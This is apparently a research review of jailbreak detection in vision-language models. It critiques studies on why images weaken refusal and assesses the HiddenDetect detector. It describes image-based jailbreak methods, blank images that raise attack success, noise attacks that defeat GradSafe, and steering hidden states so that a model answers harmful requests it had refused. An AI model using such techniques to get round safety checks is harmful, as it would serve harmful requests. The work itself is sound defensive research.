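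- the margin, $2/\|w\|$, which is the width of the strip that a linear classifier with weights $w$ leaves between the two groups, with some errors allowed;
- the silhouette, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a prompt's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other, averaged over all prompts;
- the distance ratio, which is the distance between the centres of the two groups divided by the average spread within them.

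A prompt at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 5 from the other has a silhouette of 0.6. A silhouette near zero means the groups overlap. Since the three measures have different scales, the method subtracts each measure's median over all layers, divides by its interquartile range and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A layer's score is the average of its three numbers, so a layer at the median on every measure scores 0.5.

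The main test uses SGXSTest, which has 100 pairs of almost identical text prompts. One prompt in each pair is harmful and the other is not, so topic and style are unlikely to explain a separation between them. In LLaVA, layer 16 scored highest at 0.799, just ahead of layer 15 at 0.789 and layer 14 at 0.780. A repeat of the analysis used other prompts, including some from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and some from AdvBench, a collection of harmful ones.

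| Prompts | Three best layers | Correlation with the SGXSTest scores |
|---|---|---|
| SGXSTest, near-identical pairs | 16, 15, 14 | – |
| XSTest | 18, 16, 17 | 0.98 |
| Unpaired mix with and without images | 17, 18, 16 | 0.82 |
| Random prompts from Alpaca and AdvBench | 20, 17, 19 | 0.73 |
| AdvBench prompts matched to similar Alpaca prompts | 17, 16, 20 | 0.54 |

All the best layers fall between 14 and 20. The unpaired mix is the most relevant to image jailbreaks because SGXSTest contains no images, but the best layers for the two are close. Unlike the pairs in SGXSTest, the unpaired mix doesn't control for style and topic. Near-identical pairs with images would be a better test.

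The layer scores also correlated at more than 0.8 with the performance of detectors trained on each layer's hidden states, across the 32 layers of LLaVA and the 28 of a Qwen model. According to the paper, they identified good layers better than $F'$ did. That comparison is somewhat unfair because $F'$ is meant to choose layers for a score based on refusal words, and the best layers for that score may well be different.

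The paper suggests that the later layers, 20 to 31 in LLaVA, specialise in predicting the next token and may discard information about safety. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal-word score discriminates best at layers 22 to 24, which fall within this range. If the later layers do discard safety information, much of it must survive at least that far.

### Whether the information is lost

A shrinking gap could mean that the late layers erase the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, or that they preserve it in a form that neither refusal words nor a t-SNE map reveals. A classifier trained on the model's output can help distinguish the two cases, and Wang and colleagues trained one as a baseline for their method.

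The classifier was a logistic regression on the logits for the first word of the reply, trained on 330 examples from six datasets. The table gives the share of prompts it classified correctly. The MM-Vet prompts are harmless, and the other columns come from the datasets that Wang and colleagues use to measure safety.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | VLGuard | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 98.68% | 100% | 86.76% | 69.72% |
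| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.46% | 95.00% | 59.19% | 87.50% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 99.81% | 100% | 82.11% | 77.98% |

Without any defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 97.86% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts. Yet a simple classifier could identify almost all of those prompts as harmful from the logits for the first words of the model's replies. For this dataset, the difference between harmful and harmless inputs is therefore still present at the output.

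The classifier does much worse on VLGuard, especially with LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it scores 59.19%. Wang and colleagues list VLGuard among the safety sets, so this score is presumably the share of harmful prompts that the classifier caught. A classifier that labelled everything harmful would score 100%, so its error rate on the harmless prompts in MM-Vet also matters. It wrongly flagged between 12.5% and 30.3% of them, depending on the model.

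The distinctive layout of MM-SafetyBench may contribute to the high scores on it, but does not fully explain them. When Wang and colleagues used harmful and harmless prompts that share the layout, and trained the classifier on only ten examples, it still reached an AUROC of 0.998 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The same kind of test on VLGuard used both its harmful and its harmless prompts. The classifier for LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 90.30% but an AUROC of only 0.50, the level of chance. This could happen if 90.30% of the test prompts were harmful and the classifier labelled every prompt harmful. The reported F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, is 94.90%, exactly as it would be in that case. The 90.30% accuracy is therefore no evidence that the classifier could recognise harm.

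This failure doesn't prove that LLaVA-1.5-7B had lost the information. Ten examples are very few for fitting a classifier to tens of thousands of logits, and on the same test the classifiers for MiniGPT-v2-7B and Qwen-VL-7B had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92. To settle the question for VLGuard, researchers would have to train the same kind of classifier on layer 15 and on the output, with the same prompts and many more examples.

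*First Token Matters* examined text-only reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which open almost every response with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even responses that end in a refusal. In the last layer of one of them, "Okay" had a probability of 55% and "Alright" 45%, while "I" was close to zero. Refusal words became less probable in the deep layers even when the model eventually refused.

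Forcing the models to begin with "Safety" instead of their usual first word lowered the attack success rate on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model. Adding a refusal direction to the hidden states at that position similarly lowered the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%. The models could evidently still refuse these requests, even when their usual opening led to an answer.

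Part of this improvement probably reflects general caution. A longer safety prefix raised the 8B model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 5.2% to 22.4%. The paper also found that the 8B model's refusal signal dropped at the first generated word for some harmless prompts, so the drop isn't specific to harmful ones. This drop occurs between consecutive token positions, unlike the decline across layers at a single position. A vision-language model that reasons before answering may also tend to open with "Okay", which would weaken the signal from refusal words in its last layers too.

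### Evidence that late layers matter most

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, report a refusal signal that grows with depth. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Phi-3-Vision harmless questions about images. They asked each question twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to be cautious and abstain if the image didn't clearly show the answer. On one question set, VQA-v2, the cautious instructions raised abstentions from zero to 32% for Qwen3-VL and from zero to 13% for LLaVA.

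They computed a direction for each layer, as Epifantsev and colleagues did for refusals, but used the difference between the averages for abstentions and answers under the cautious instructions. They then measured how far the cautious instructions moved the hidden states along this direction. In Qwen3-VL, the shift grew progressively larger from the middle layers onwards for questions that led to abstentions, and stayed smaller for the others. The pattern was weaker in LLaVA, and in Phi-3-Vision the two groups largely overlapped at every layer.

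Gupta and Chakraborty also intervened in the network, which gives causal evidence that $F'$ and the t-SNE maps do not provide. Subtracting the direction from the hidden states reduced Qwen3-VL's abstentions on VQA-v2 from 32% to 9%, and adding it raised them to 45%. When they intervened on one layer at a time, changing a later layer had a much larger effect than changing an early one.

The results of the late-layer interventions don't necessarily mean that the model makes its decision in those layers. The size of each change was the distance between the two group averages at that layer, which probably increases with depth, so the late interventions may have been larger. There are also fewer layers left to counteract a late change. The growth in the signal is similarly hard to interpret, because the projection isn't divided by the length of the hidden state and will increase if hidden states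 get longer.

The signal also concerns a different behaviour. The measured direction separates answering from declining for lack of evidence, which may have little to do with recognising harm. The questions were harmless, and the cautious instructions supplied the sentence "I cannot determine the answer from the image." On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, removing the direction cut Qwen3-VL's abstentions from 56% to 1%. Correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and wrong ones by 30, so the additional answers were about as accurate as guesses.

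*Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that harm and refusal are separate signals in a text model. If they are also separate in vision-language models, growth in the late layers can coexist with a fading gap in HiddenDetect's score. When a jailbreak succeeds, the harm signal may appear in the middle layers without the late signal that accompanies a refusal. Testing this in a vision-language model would require harmful image prompts sorted by whether the model refused them. If the explanation is right, both groups should differ from harmless prompts in the middle layers, but only the refused prompts should still differ along a refusal direction near the output.

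## Why adding an image weakens refusal

Vision-language models often refuse harmful content written as text but respond to it when it is presented as an image. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The hidden states produced by the image may differ too much from those produced by equivalent text to trigger a refusal, the image may cause the model to represent the whole input as safer, or the model may represent the harm but still fail to refuse. The third explanation would be the most favourable for detection, because evidence of harm would remain in the middle layers even when a jailbreak succeeds.

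### The same content in words and pictures

Xu and colleagues measured the gap with 20,531 toxic images. About half show alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives or insulting gestures, and the rest show blood or pornography. They used LLaVA-NEXT (also known as LLaVA-1.6) to caption each image, so every image has a text counterpart with roughly the same meaning.

Each VLM received either the picture or the caption, with an instruction to describe the toxic content. The language model it was based on also received the captions. LLaMA-2-7B then judged the responses, and every non-toxic response counted as a successful defence. The defence rate therefore includes harmless replies that missed the point as well as refusals. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

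| VLM | Content | Language model, caption | VLM, caption | VLM, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Guns | 52.46 | 51.94 | 1.95 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Blood | 12.31 | 11.72 | 0.56 |
| InstructBLIP | Guns | 39.45 | 39.27 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Knives | 89.01 | 88.73 | 5.40 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Alcohol | 85.05 | 83.25 | 5.48 |

Visual training barely changed how the models handled toxic text, even if it weakened some of the attention heads involved in refusals. When the toxic content came as images, the rate of successful defence never exceeded 5.72% for any of the three models in any of the seven categories. LLaVA-1.6 can't simply have failed to recognise the guns in the images, since a model from the same family described them clearly enough that about half of the captions led to a successful defence.

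The task probably exaggerates the danger, since describing a photograph of a beer is harmless in most settings. The 83.25% rate for captions about alcohol seems to depend more on certain words than on whether the content is harmful.

Results are more mixed in tests that ask for harmful help. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared text prompts with the image versions in MM-SafetyBench. Across five VLMs, replacing the harmful words with a generated picture changed the average attack success rate by less than five percentage points, and the rate fell for three of the models. Writing the harmful words into the image raised the average rate by 19 to 25 points. The effect also varied widely by topic. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a generated picture raised the success rate from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity but lowered it from 59.6%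 to 18.8% for malware.

### Mismatched hidden states

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers train VLMs. The usual training rewards correct answers about images but doesn't require the hidden states for a picture of a gun to resemble those for the word "gun". The layers that trigger refusals learned to do so from text, so they may not respond to a picture whose hidden states differ from those for text.

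Xu and colleagues compared the two forms at each layer by averaging the hidden states of the image tokens and of the caption tokens separately, then computing the cosine between the two averages. In the layers where refusal starts according to their $D_j$ measure, the cosine was well below the similarity of the same pairs in CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions. This is weak evidence, because cosines from two models have no common scale. The similarity between each picture and the captions of other pictures would be a better baseline.

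Their interventions are more informative. Blocking attention to toxic words, five layers at a time, reduced refusals most when the blocked layers were those identified by $D_j$. Attention to those words also peaks in these layers. The experiment used no images, so it shows in which layers attention to toxic words affects refusal, but not how adding an image weakens it.

The second intervention works on images directly. Let $I_j^k$ be the hidden state of image token $k$ after layer $j$, and $T_j$ the hidden states of the caption's tokens after the same layer. Xu and colleagues added the caption's average to every image token:

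$$I_j^k \leftarrow I_j^k + \text{mean}(T_j)$$

They again changed five layers at a time. The model successfully defended against toxic images considerably more often, and the increase was largest when they changed the layers that $D_j$ identifies. The model can evidently refuse an image if the image positions contain something close enough to toxic text.

However, the addition also gives the model a summary of a caption that it might refuse anyway, so refusals could rise even if the original image states had matched the text well. A useful control would be to add the average of a toxic caption to a harmless picture. If that produced just as many refusals, the effect would depend little on the picture's contents.

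Retraining the model tests the explanation without this problem. Xu and colleagues trained a LLaVA-style VLM with an extra objective that pulls each picture's hidden states towards those of its caption at every layer, and gave it no safety training on images. Its defence rate was 30.83% for pictures of guns and 29.42% for knives, compared with 1.95% and 1.22% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. That language model reached 52.46% and 45.91% on the captions, so matching pictures to captions more closely recovered more than half of the caption defence rate in both categories.

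The new model retrieves a related text for each image and processes the two together. Some of the gain may come from this text, since the retrieval pool included 5,000 toxic texts. But even without the retrieved text, the model did better than LLaVA-1.5. This is good evidence that mismatched hidden states contribute to the gap, though they may not account for all of it.

### A shift towards the safe side

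Zou and colleagues claim more specifically that images move the hidden state towards the region where harmless text usually lies. They call this safety perception distortion. Their evidence comes mainly from LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. As in Xu and colleagues' study, each input has two versions with the same typed question, one with an image and one with a caption instead.

Zou and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on text were about 90% accurate, but probes trained and tested on image inputs reached only about 65%. When they tested the text-trained probes on image inputs, accuracy fell to about 60%. The probes labelled about 95% of the safe inputs and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe, so nearly all the errors were unsafe inputs labelled as safe.

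To measure the shift itself, they computed two differences between average hidden states at the last-token position:

$$s_l = \text{mean}_{\text{safe text}}(x_l) - \text{mean}_{\text{unsafe text}}(x_l)$$

$$m_l = \text{mean}_{\text{with image}}(x_l) - \text{mean}_{\text{with caption}}(x_l)$$

One vector points from the hidden state for unsafe text to the hidden state for safe text. Another is the change in hidden state when an image replaces a caption. A positive cosine between the two vectors means that images move the hidden state towards the safe side.

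The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Adding a blank image to harmful text also gave a positive cosine, so part of the effect doesn't depend on what the image shows. Zou and colleagues report a clear correlation between the cosine and the attack success rate, but they base it on four groups of inputs. One group contains only successful attacks and another only failed ones, so their success rates had to be 100% and 0%.

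If the shift along $s_l$ causes jailbreaks, undoing it should prevent them. Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC, removes the part of each input's shift that lies along $s_l$ and keeps the rest, which puts the input at the same point as its caption on the scale from unsafe to safe. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and harmful words in images, this reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the 49.2% rate for plain text prompts.

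They also had each VLM classify inputs as safe or unsafe. With ShiftDC, accuracy on image inputs rose to about the same level as on text, while false alarms on harmless datasets rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. A method that only made the models more likely to refuse, or to call everything unsafe, would probably not produce this result.

Like other directions computed from harmful and harmless text, $s_l$ mixes signs of harm with signs of refusal. An image that suppressed only the refusal part would also move the hidden state towards the "safe" side.

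### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this is roughly what happens. They first criticise the usual test prompts, in which the image carries all the harm. For example, a request for instructions on hacking into personal devices becomes a request to demonstrate "this activity", with a picture of hacking. If the model answers, the cause could be the new wording instead of the image. The picture may also fail to convey the harm, especially for an abstract subject such as fraud. The objection about wording applies less to Zou and colleagues' comparison of images with captions, which keeps the typed question the same.

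Wei and colleagues kept the harmful request in the text prompt and added an image. Even a blank image raised the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% on HADES, a set of 750 harmful prompts. Because the request was still in plain text, it is hard to attribute the increase to the model being unable to read it.

They then sorted 7,290 harmful inputs by whether the model refused them, and compared both groups with 3,000 harmless inputs. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first direction separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the second separated refused from answered ones. Linear probes also separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. The successful jailbreaks occupied a different region from both the refusals and the harmless inputs.

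This pattern is expected if harm and refusal are separate signals, but the first separation is weaker evidence than it looks. The harmless inputs come from a different dataset, and the harmful ones state their purpose in words. A probe could therefore tell them apart by style or by the typed request, without using the image.

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction, $d_l$, which points from the average refused input to the average answered one. They then remove the image from each input and take the cosine between the resulting shift in the hidden state and $d_l$. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine tends to be above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. It also depends on what the image shows. When they reduce the noise covering harmful images, both the shift and the attack success rate increase.

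Subtracting the shift along $d_l$ reduced the jailbreak success rate on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%. Subtracting a change of the same size in a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding the average shift of successful jailbreaks along $d_l$ to the representations of harmful inputs that the model had refused made it answer 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% for a random direction.

These results are strong evidence about what controls refusal, but they are little evidence about whether the model recognizes harm. A direction computed from refused and answered inputs should control refusals whether the model misjudges the harm or judges it correctly and answers anyway. Wei and colleagues' comparison with ShiftDC, which reduced the rate only to 72.9% on the same prompts, has the same limitation. Wei and colleagues compute their direction from the outcomes themselves, so it would probably control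 those outcomes better than ShiftDC under any of the explanations.

The effect is also much smaller in newer models. On HADES prompts with both a generated picture and written text, the attack success rate without any defence was 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The detailed analysis of hidden states covers three older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

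### Warnings that come late in the answer

Wei and colleagues also point out that many jailbroken answers contain a warning, for instance that the activity is illegal. They take this as a sign that the model recognised the harm. Their search for warnings is generous, however. It counts any answer with the phrase "it is essential to", which one of their own example answers uses to advise a hacker to cover their tracks. (The same answer does end with a real warning.)

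A real warning isn't conclusive either, because when the model writes it, its input already includes its own harmful answer. The harm may be much easier to recognise there than in the original picture.

In a pilot experiment for *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B harmful prompts from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and recorded where each refusal phrase appeared in the answer, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. As they raised the limit on answer length, the phrases became concentrated near the end. They call this delayed safety awareness and suggest that the model gradually detects the harm as it generates the answer.

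The length limit could explain part of the trend more simply. If a model places its warning at word 230 of a 250-word answer, a 100-word limit cuts it off and the experiment doesn't record it. With a 250-word limit, the same warning is recorded at a relative position of 0.92, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The list of phrases is also broad, and includes "avoid" and "restricted", which can easily occur in harmful advice.

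The later conference version revises the finding. In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues report that safety-related words appear at the start and end of answers but are largely absent in between. They also plotted hidden states for 600 harmful and harmless prompts, in pairs with similar text but different images. The hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts were distinguishable when the model generated its first token but became harder to distinguish in the middle of the answer. This suggests that the signal is present before the answer starts and then weakens, rather than that recognition begins late.

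The delay in Tang and colleagues' work occurs across the words of the answer, and the model runs through all its layers for each new word. The delay that Jiang and colleagues found occurs across layers at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. A refusal signal could peak in a late layer without any warning appearing in the answer, or peak in an early layer and still be followed by a warning 200 words later. A detector that reads only the prompt can be affected by the delay across layers but cannot observe the delay across words.

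### What a detector could still find

If the mismatch account is right, a detector built from text should often fail on images, because it detects the form that harm takes in text. HiddenDetect's refusal score could be low on images for the same reason. A detector trained on images might still work if the hidden states for images represent the harm in some other form.

Safety perception distortion could cause two problems. The first is a misplaced threshold. A text detector might score harmful captions at 4 and harmless ones at 0, with a threshold of 2. If an image lowers every score by 3, harmful inputs score 1 and harmless ones −3, so the detector misses all the harmful inputs. The AUROC is still 1, and moving the threshold to −1 solves the problem. The second, more serious problem is that harmful and harmless image inputs may be intermixed, as the 65% accuracy of the image probes suggests,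 in which case no threshold will separate them well.

If the model recognises harm without refusing, a detector that measures harm should catch successful jailbreaks, and one that measures only refusal should miss them. HiddenDetect's score mixes harm and refusal, so its detection rate could fall between the two.

The clearest way to distinguish these accounts is to test whether a classifier trained on image inputs can detect the harm. Zou and colleagues' probes mostly failed to detect it, but other results for the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, conflict with theirs. Wang and colleagues' first-word classifier detected harm almost perfectly on MM-SafetyBench, though not on VLGuard. The paired prompts in *SafetyReminder* were also distinguishable, and because the text in each pair is similar, the difference presumably comes from the image. A classifier can therefore detect harm in at least some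 image inputs that the model answers, but there is no good evidence that this holds for every kind of image.

An experiment in *SafetyReminder* tests whether a readable harm signal is enough to produce a refusal. Tang and colleagues trained a soft prompt, a few artificial tokens inserted into the answer, to make a jailbroken model refuse again. When they trained it only to make harmful and harmless hidden states easier for a classifier to separate, the average attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%. When they also trained it to produce refusals, the rate fell to 6.2%.

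Tang and colleagues suspect that training merely fitted the first soft prompt to the classifier. Even so, the result shows that a model can have a clear harm signal in its hidden states and still not refuse. This supports recognition without refusal more directly than the interventions along $d_l$ do.

Different explanations can also apply to different inputs. When the typed text states the harmful request explicitly, it is in a form that the model's safety training covers, so recognition without refusal is the most plausible explanation. When the harm appears only in the image, mismatched hidden states may weaken recognition as well, particularly for subjects that are hard to depict. A detector that works on the first kind of input could therefore do much worse on the second, even if both kinds succeed equally often as jailbreaks.

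## Detection without training: summing refusal scores over layers

HiddenDetect flags a prompt as unsafe when the sum of its refusal scores over the safety-aware layers exceeds a threshold. Jiang and colleagues tested it on three VLMs and report average AUROCs between 0.826 and 0.922, well above the other detectors they tried. They call the method training-free because it fits no weights. However, the refusal words, the layers and the threshold still have to be chosen, and some of the prompts used to choose the layers closely resemble the test data.

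### The algorithm

The detector handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Run the model once over the image and text, and keep the last-token hidden state after each safety-aware layer.
2. Apply the logit lens to each of these hidden states and compute the refusal score $F_l$.
3. Compute the area under the scores with the trapezoid rule.
4. Flag the prompt if the area exceeds a threshold $t$.

The trapezoid rule treats the scores as points on a curve, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area underneath. If the safety-aware layers run from $s$ to $e$, the area is

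$$S = \sum_{l=s}^{e-1} \frac{F_l + F_{l+1}}{2} = \sum_{l=s}^{e} F_l - \frac{F_s + F_e}{2}$$

This is the sum of the scores, with the first and last layers given half weight. Jiang and colleagues call this area "AUC", but it is unrelated to the AUROC that measures how well the detector works.

The table gives invented scores for a model whose safety-aware layers are 10 to 14.

| Layer | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | Area |
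|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Benign prompt | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

For the harmful prompt, the three middle scores add up to 0.24 and half of each end score adds another 0.05. With a threshold of 0.20, the detector flags the harmful prompt and lets the benign one through. A detector that used only layer 14 couldn't distinguish the two prompts.

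The method adds little computation, because the model has to process the whole prompt before it can write its first word anyway, and the detector adds only the lens readings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, reading 14 layers takes about 1.8 billion multiplications. That is roughly a quarter of the multiplications a model with seven billion parameters needs to process one token of the prompt, and an image alone usually adds hundreds of tokens. If the detector doesn't flag the prompt, the model can start its answer from the same pass.

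Summing discards the order of the scores. A prompt that scores high in the first few safety-aware layers can have the same total as one that scores high in the last few. Jiang and colleagues found that scores for jailbreaks with images peak in late layers, but their detector doesn't use the peak's position.

### Results on three models

The text tests use XSTest and FigTxt. According to Jiang and colleagues' code repository, FigTxt has 300 handcrafted benign questions and 350 harmful instructions from seven of FigStep's ten topics. Half of the benign questions copy the step-by-step format of the harmful instructions, which makes it harder for a detector to tell them apart by format alone.

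The image tests use harmful prompts from all ten FigStep topics and from eight of the 13 scenarios in MM-SafetyBench. The benign prompts for both come from MM-Vet, which has 218 questions according to *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Because the harmful and benign sets differ in size, Jiang and colleagues sampled randomly to make them roughly equal.

The eight scenarios are probably the eight of the 13 that Liu and colleagues built around harmful phrases, though the repository's description doesn't list them. The other five cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered between 79% and 95% of the questions in those five scenarios even when they were asked as plain text. Leaving them out is reasonable, since few people would call a question about investments a jailbreak, but it also makes the test easier.

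The table gives the AUROC of HiddenDetect on each set, with GradSafe's average for comparison.

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep images | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

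The headings for the two image sets follow the version that Jiang and colleagues published at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. The preprint swaps them, which would give LLaVA 0.997 on FigStep images and 0.846 on MM-SafetyBench. The conference headings are probably correct, because an experiment on the choice of layers, which has the same headings in both versions, also gives a higher score for MM-SafetyBench (0.977) than for FigStep images (0.830).

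FigStep images are therefore among the hardest sets for all three models. This may be partly due to the choice of topics. The ten FigStep topics probably include medical or legal advice, in which case some of the "harmful" prompts are fairly innocent. Jiang and colleagues seem to have removed prompts of that kind from MM-SafetyBench.

GradSafe (Xie et al., 2024) is the best baseline in the table for every model. It calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make an agreeable reply such as "Sure" more likely, and flags a prompt if those changes resemble the ones for known unsafe prompts. This requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass. HiddenDetect's average AUROC is 0.10 to 0.13 higher than GradSafe's. With about 218 prompts in each class, an AUROC near 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.04, so chance probably doesn't explain the lead.

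It's harder to tell whether the baselines were run under good conditions. The average for one baseline, which uses GPT-4V as a detector, falls from 0.752 in the LLaVA tests to 0.674 in the Qwen-VL-Chat tests. The test sets are the same, so the two averages should be almost equal if GPT-4V judged only the prompts. It may have judged each model's replies instead, but the paper doesn't describe the set-up. The text also cites averages for another baseline, Gradient Cuff, that are missing from the results table.

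LLaVA-1.6-7B uses a version of Vicuna as its language model, and *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) lists Vicuna-1.5-7B as the language model of CogVLM. Qwen-VL-Chat is therefore the only one of the three models that shows whether the method works on a different language model, and it has the lowest scores. The single published word list may suit it less well, but most of the decline probably has another cause. HiddenDetect's score drops by 0.096 between LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, and the score of GradSafe, which doesn't use the list, drops by 0.077.

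XSTest gives some of the best evidence that the score measures more than dangerous vocabulary, because its safe prompts deliberately include dangerous-sounding words. If the score depended only on topic words such as "criminal" and "deadly", HiddenDetect should separate the safe prompts from the harmful ones poorly. But it reaches 0.868 with LLaVA, against 0.714 for GradSafe. However, XSTest has no images, and neither image test has benign prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

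Jiang and colleagues also don't report separate results, on any of the sets, for harmful prompts that the model refuses and those that it answers. Flagging a prompt that the model would have refused anyway adds little safety. Refused prompts may also be the easiest to catch, since the detector looks for signs of refusal. The overall AUROC is an average over all the harmful prompts, so if a model refused half of them, an overall figure of about 0.85 could combine 0.99 on the refused prompts with 0.70 on the answered ones, which are the ones that matter for stopping jailbreaks.

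### Which layers the score needs

Jiang and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the layers. They simply summed the scores instead of using the trapezoid rule, which they say makes a negligible difference. The paper doesn't specify the model, but it is presumably LLaVA-1.6-7B, for which they chose layers 16 to 29.

| Layers in the sum | FigTxt | FigStep images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
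| Safety-aware layers only | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| All except the safety-aware layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

For FigStep images, the layers outside the chosen range are useless on their own, and including them removes more than half of the detector's advantage over chance. Including them barely reduces its performance on MM-SafetyBench.

Adding layers can make the detector worse because the sum weights all layers equally, even those that have little to do with harm. Suppose the invented model above has two more layers after layer 14. The harmful prompt scores 0.05 at both, while the benign prompt scores 0.10 and 0.12. The areas over all seven layers are about 0.40 and 0.33, so the gap between the prompts shrinks from 0.15 to less than 0.07. A trained classifier could learn to ignore the last two layers, or even to count high scores there as a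 sign of a benign prompt, but HiddenDetect can only leave them out.

The experiment supports leaving some layers out, but it doesn't show that layers 16 to 29 are the best range. Jiang and colleagues didn't try other ranges of a similar length. They also didn't try layers 22 to 24 alone, where they saw the clearest separation, so a narrower range might have done better.

The FigTxt column also measures something slightly different from the main results, because the benign prompts for every set in this experiment come from MM-Vet. The harmful FigTxt prompts, unlike the benign ones, have no images, so the presence of an image could raise or lower the result regardless of harm. This may be why the FigTxt result is 0.925 here and 0.976 in the main table.

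The conference version of the paper labels these figures AUROC, while the preprint labels the same figures AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of harmful prompts caught. The two metrics rarely give identical numbers, so one label must be wrong. The ranking of the three options is clear enough that it would probably be the same under either metric.

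### What "training-free" means

The results table marks only HiddenDetect and GradSafe as training-free. This is an odd use of the term, because the other methods include asking GPT-4V and measuring perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text), and neither normally involves training a detector.

In practice, HiddenDetect has three parts that someone must set using examples:

- The word list comes from the model's replies and layer readings for a collection of toxic image-text pairs. The paper doesn't give the collection's size or source.
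- The layer range comes from six prompts labelled unsafe and six labelled safe.
- The threshold is "configurable", and the paper gives neither a value nor a procedure for choosing one. Any sensible choice requires scores from at least some benign prompts.

Jiang and colleagues claim that the method needs no labelled training data, but the twelve prompts are a small set of labelled data. The layers also have to be chosen again for each new model. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* re-tested HiddenDetect and got lower scores than the original paper. It worked with LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using layers 16 to 29 for one model and 22 to 26 for the other.

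Choosing a range of layers still leaves less room to overfit than training a classifier does. A model with 32 layers has only 496 possible ranges once the last layer is excluded. A linear classifier on a single hidden state has thousands of weights, and it can use any regularity in its training examples, including ones unrelated to harm.

Of GradSafe's two versions, GradSafe-Zero applies a threshold to its similarity score, while GradSafe-Adapt trains on attack examples. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore uses only GradSafe-Zero in a comparison meant to test detectors on unseen attacks. Jiang and colleagues don't say which version they ran, though the training-free label suggests GradSafe-Zero.

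Results for GradSafe-Adapt show why an untrained detector is attractive. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested it on LLaVA with five attacks. Its AUROC averaged 0.730 but varied widely between attacks. It was 1.000 on MML, which encrypts the request and has the model decrypt it, 0.969 on HADES, and 0.858 on JOOD, which transforms inputs into unfamiliar forms. On two attacks that alter images with adversarial noise, it was 0.768 (VAJM) and 0.056 (UMK). The UMK result is far worse than guessing, since the detector ranked the attack below the benign input in about 94% of pairs. Training may not be the cause, because a method that relies on gradients might fail on UMK with or without it.

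HiddenDetect could have a similar weakness that its published results don't show. Its repository includes a set built from four adversarial images, each paired with a list of harmful prompts, and a second set of 300 prompts from the JailbreakV-28K benchmark. The paper gives no results for either, and its two image sets contain no images altered with noise.

### Overlap between the examples and the tests

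The paper's appendix lists the twelve prompts used to choose the layers, so readers can compare them with the test sets. Three of the four unsafe prompts with images follow the templates of MM-SafetyBench or FigStep.

| Example prompt | Match with a test set |
|---|---|
| Unsafe 1: hacking | MM-SafetyBench wording for a generated picture with a caption below it |
| Unsafe 2: illegal online gambling | The same MM-SafetyBench wording |
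| Unsafe 3: a pornographic story for a magazine shown in the image | Neither template |
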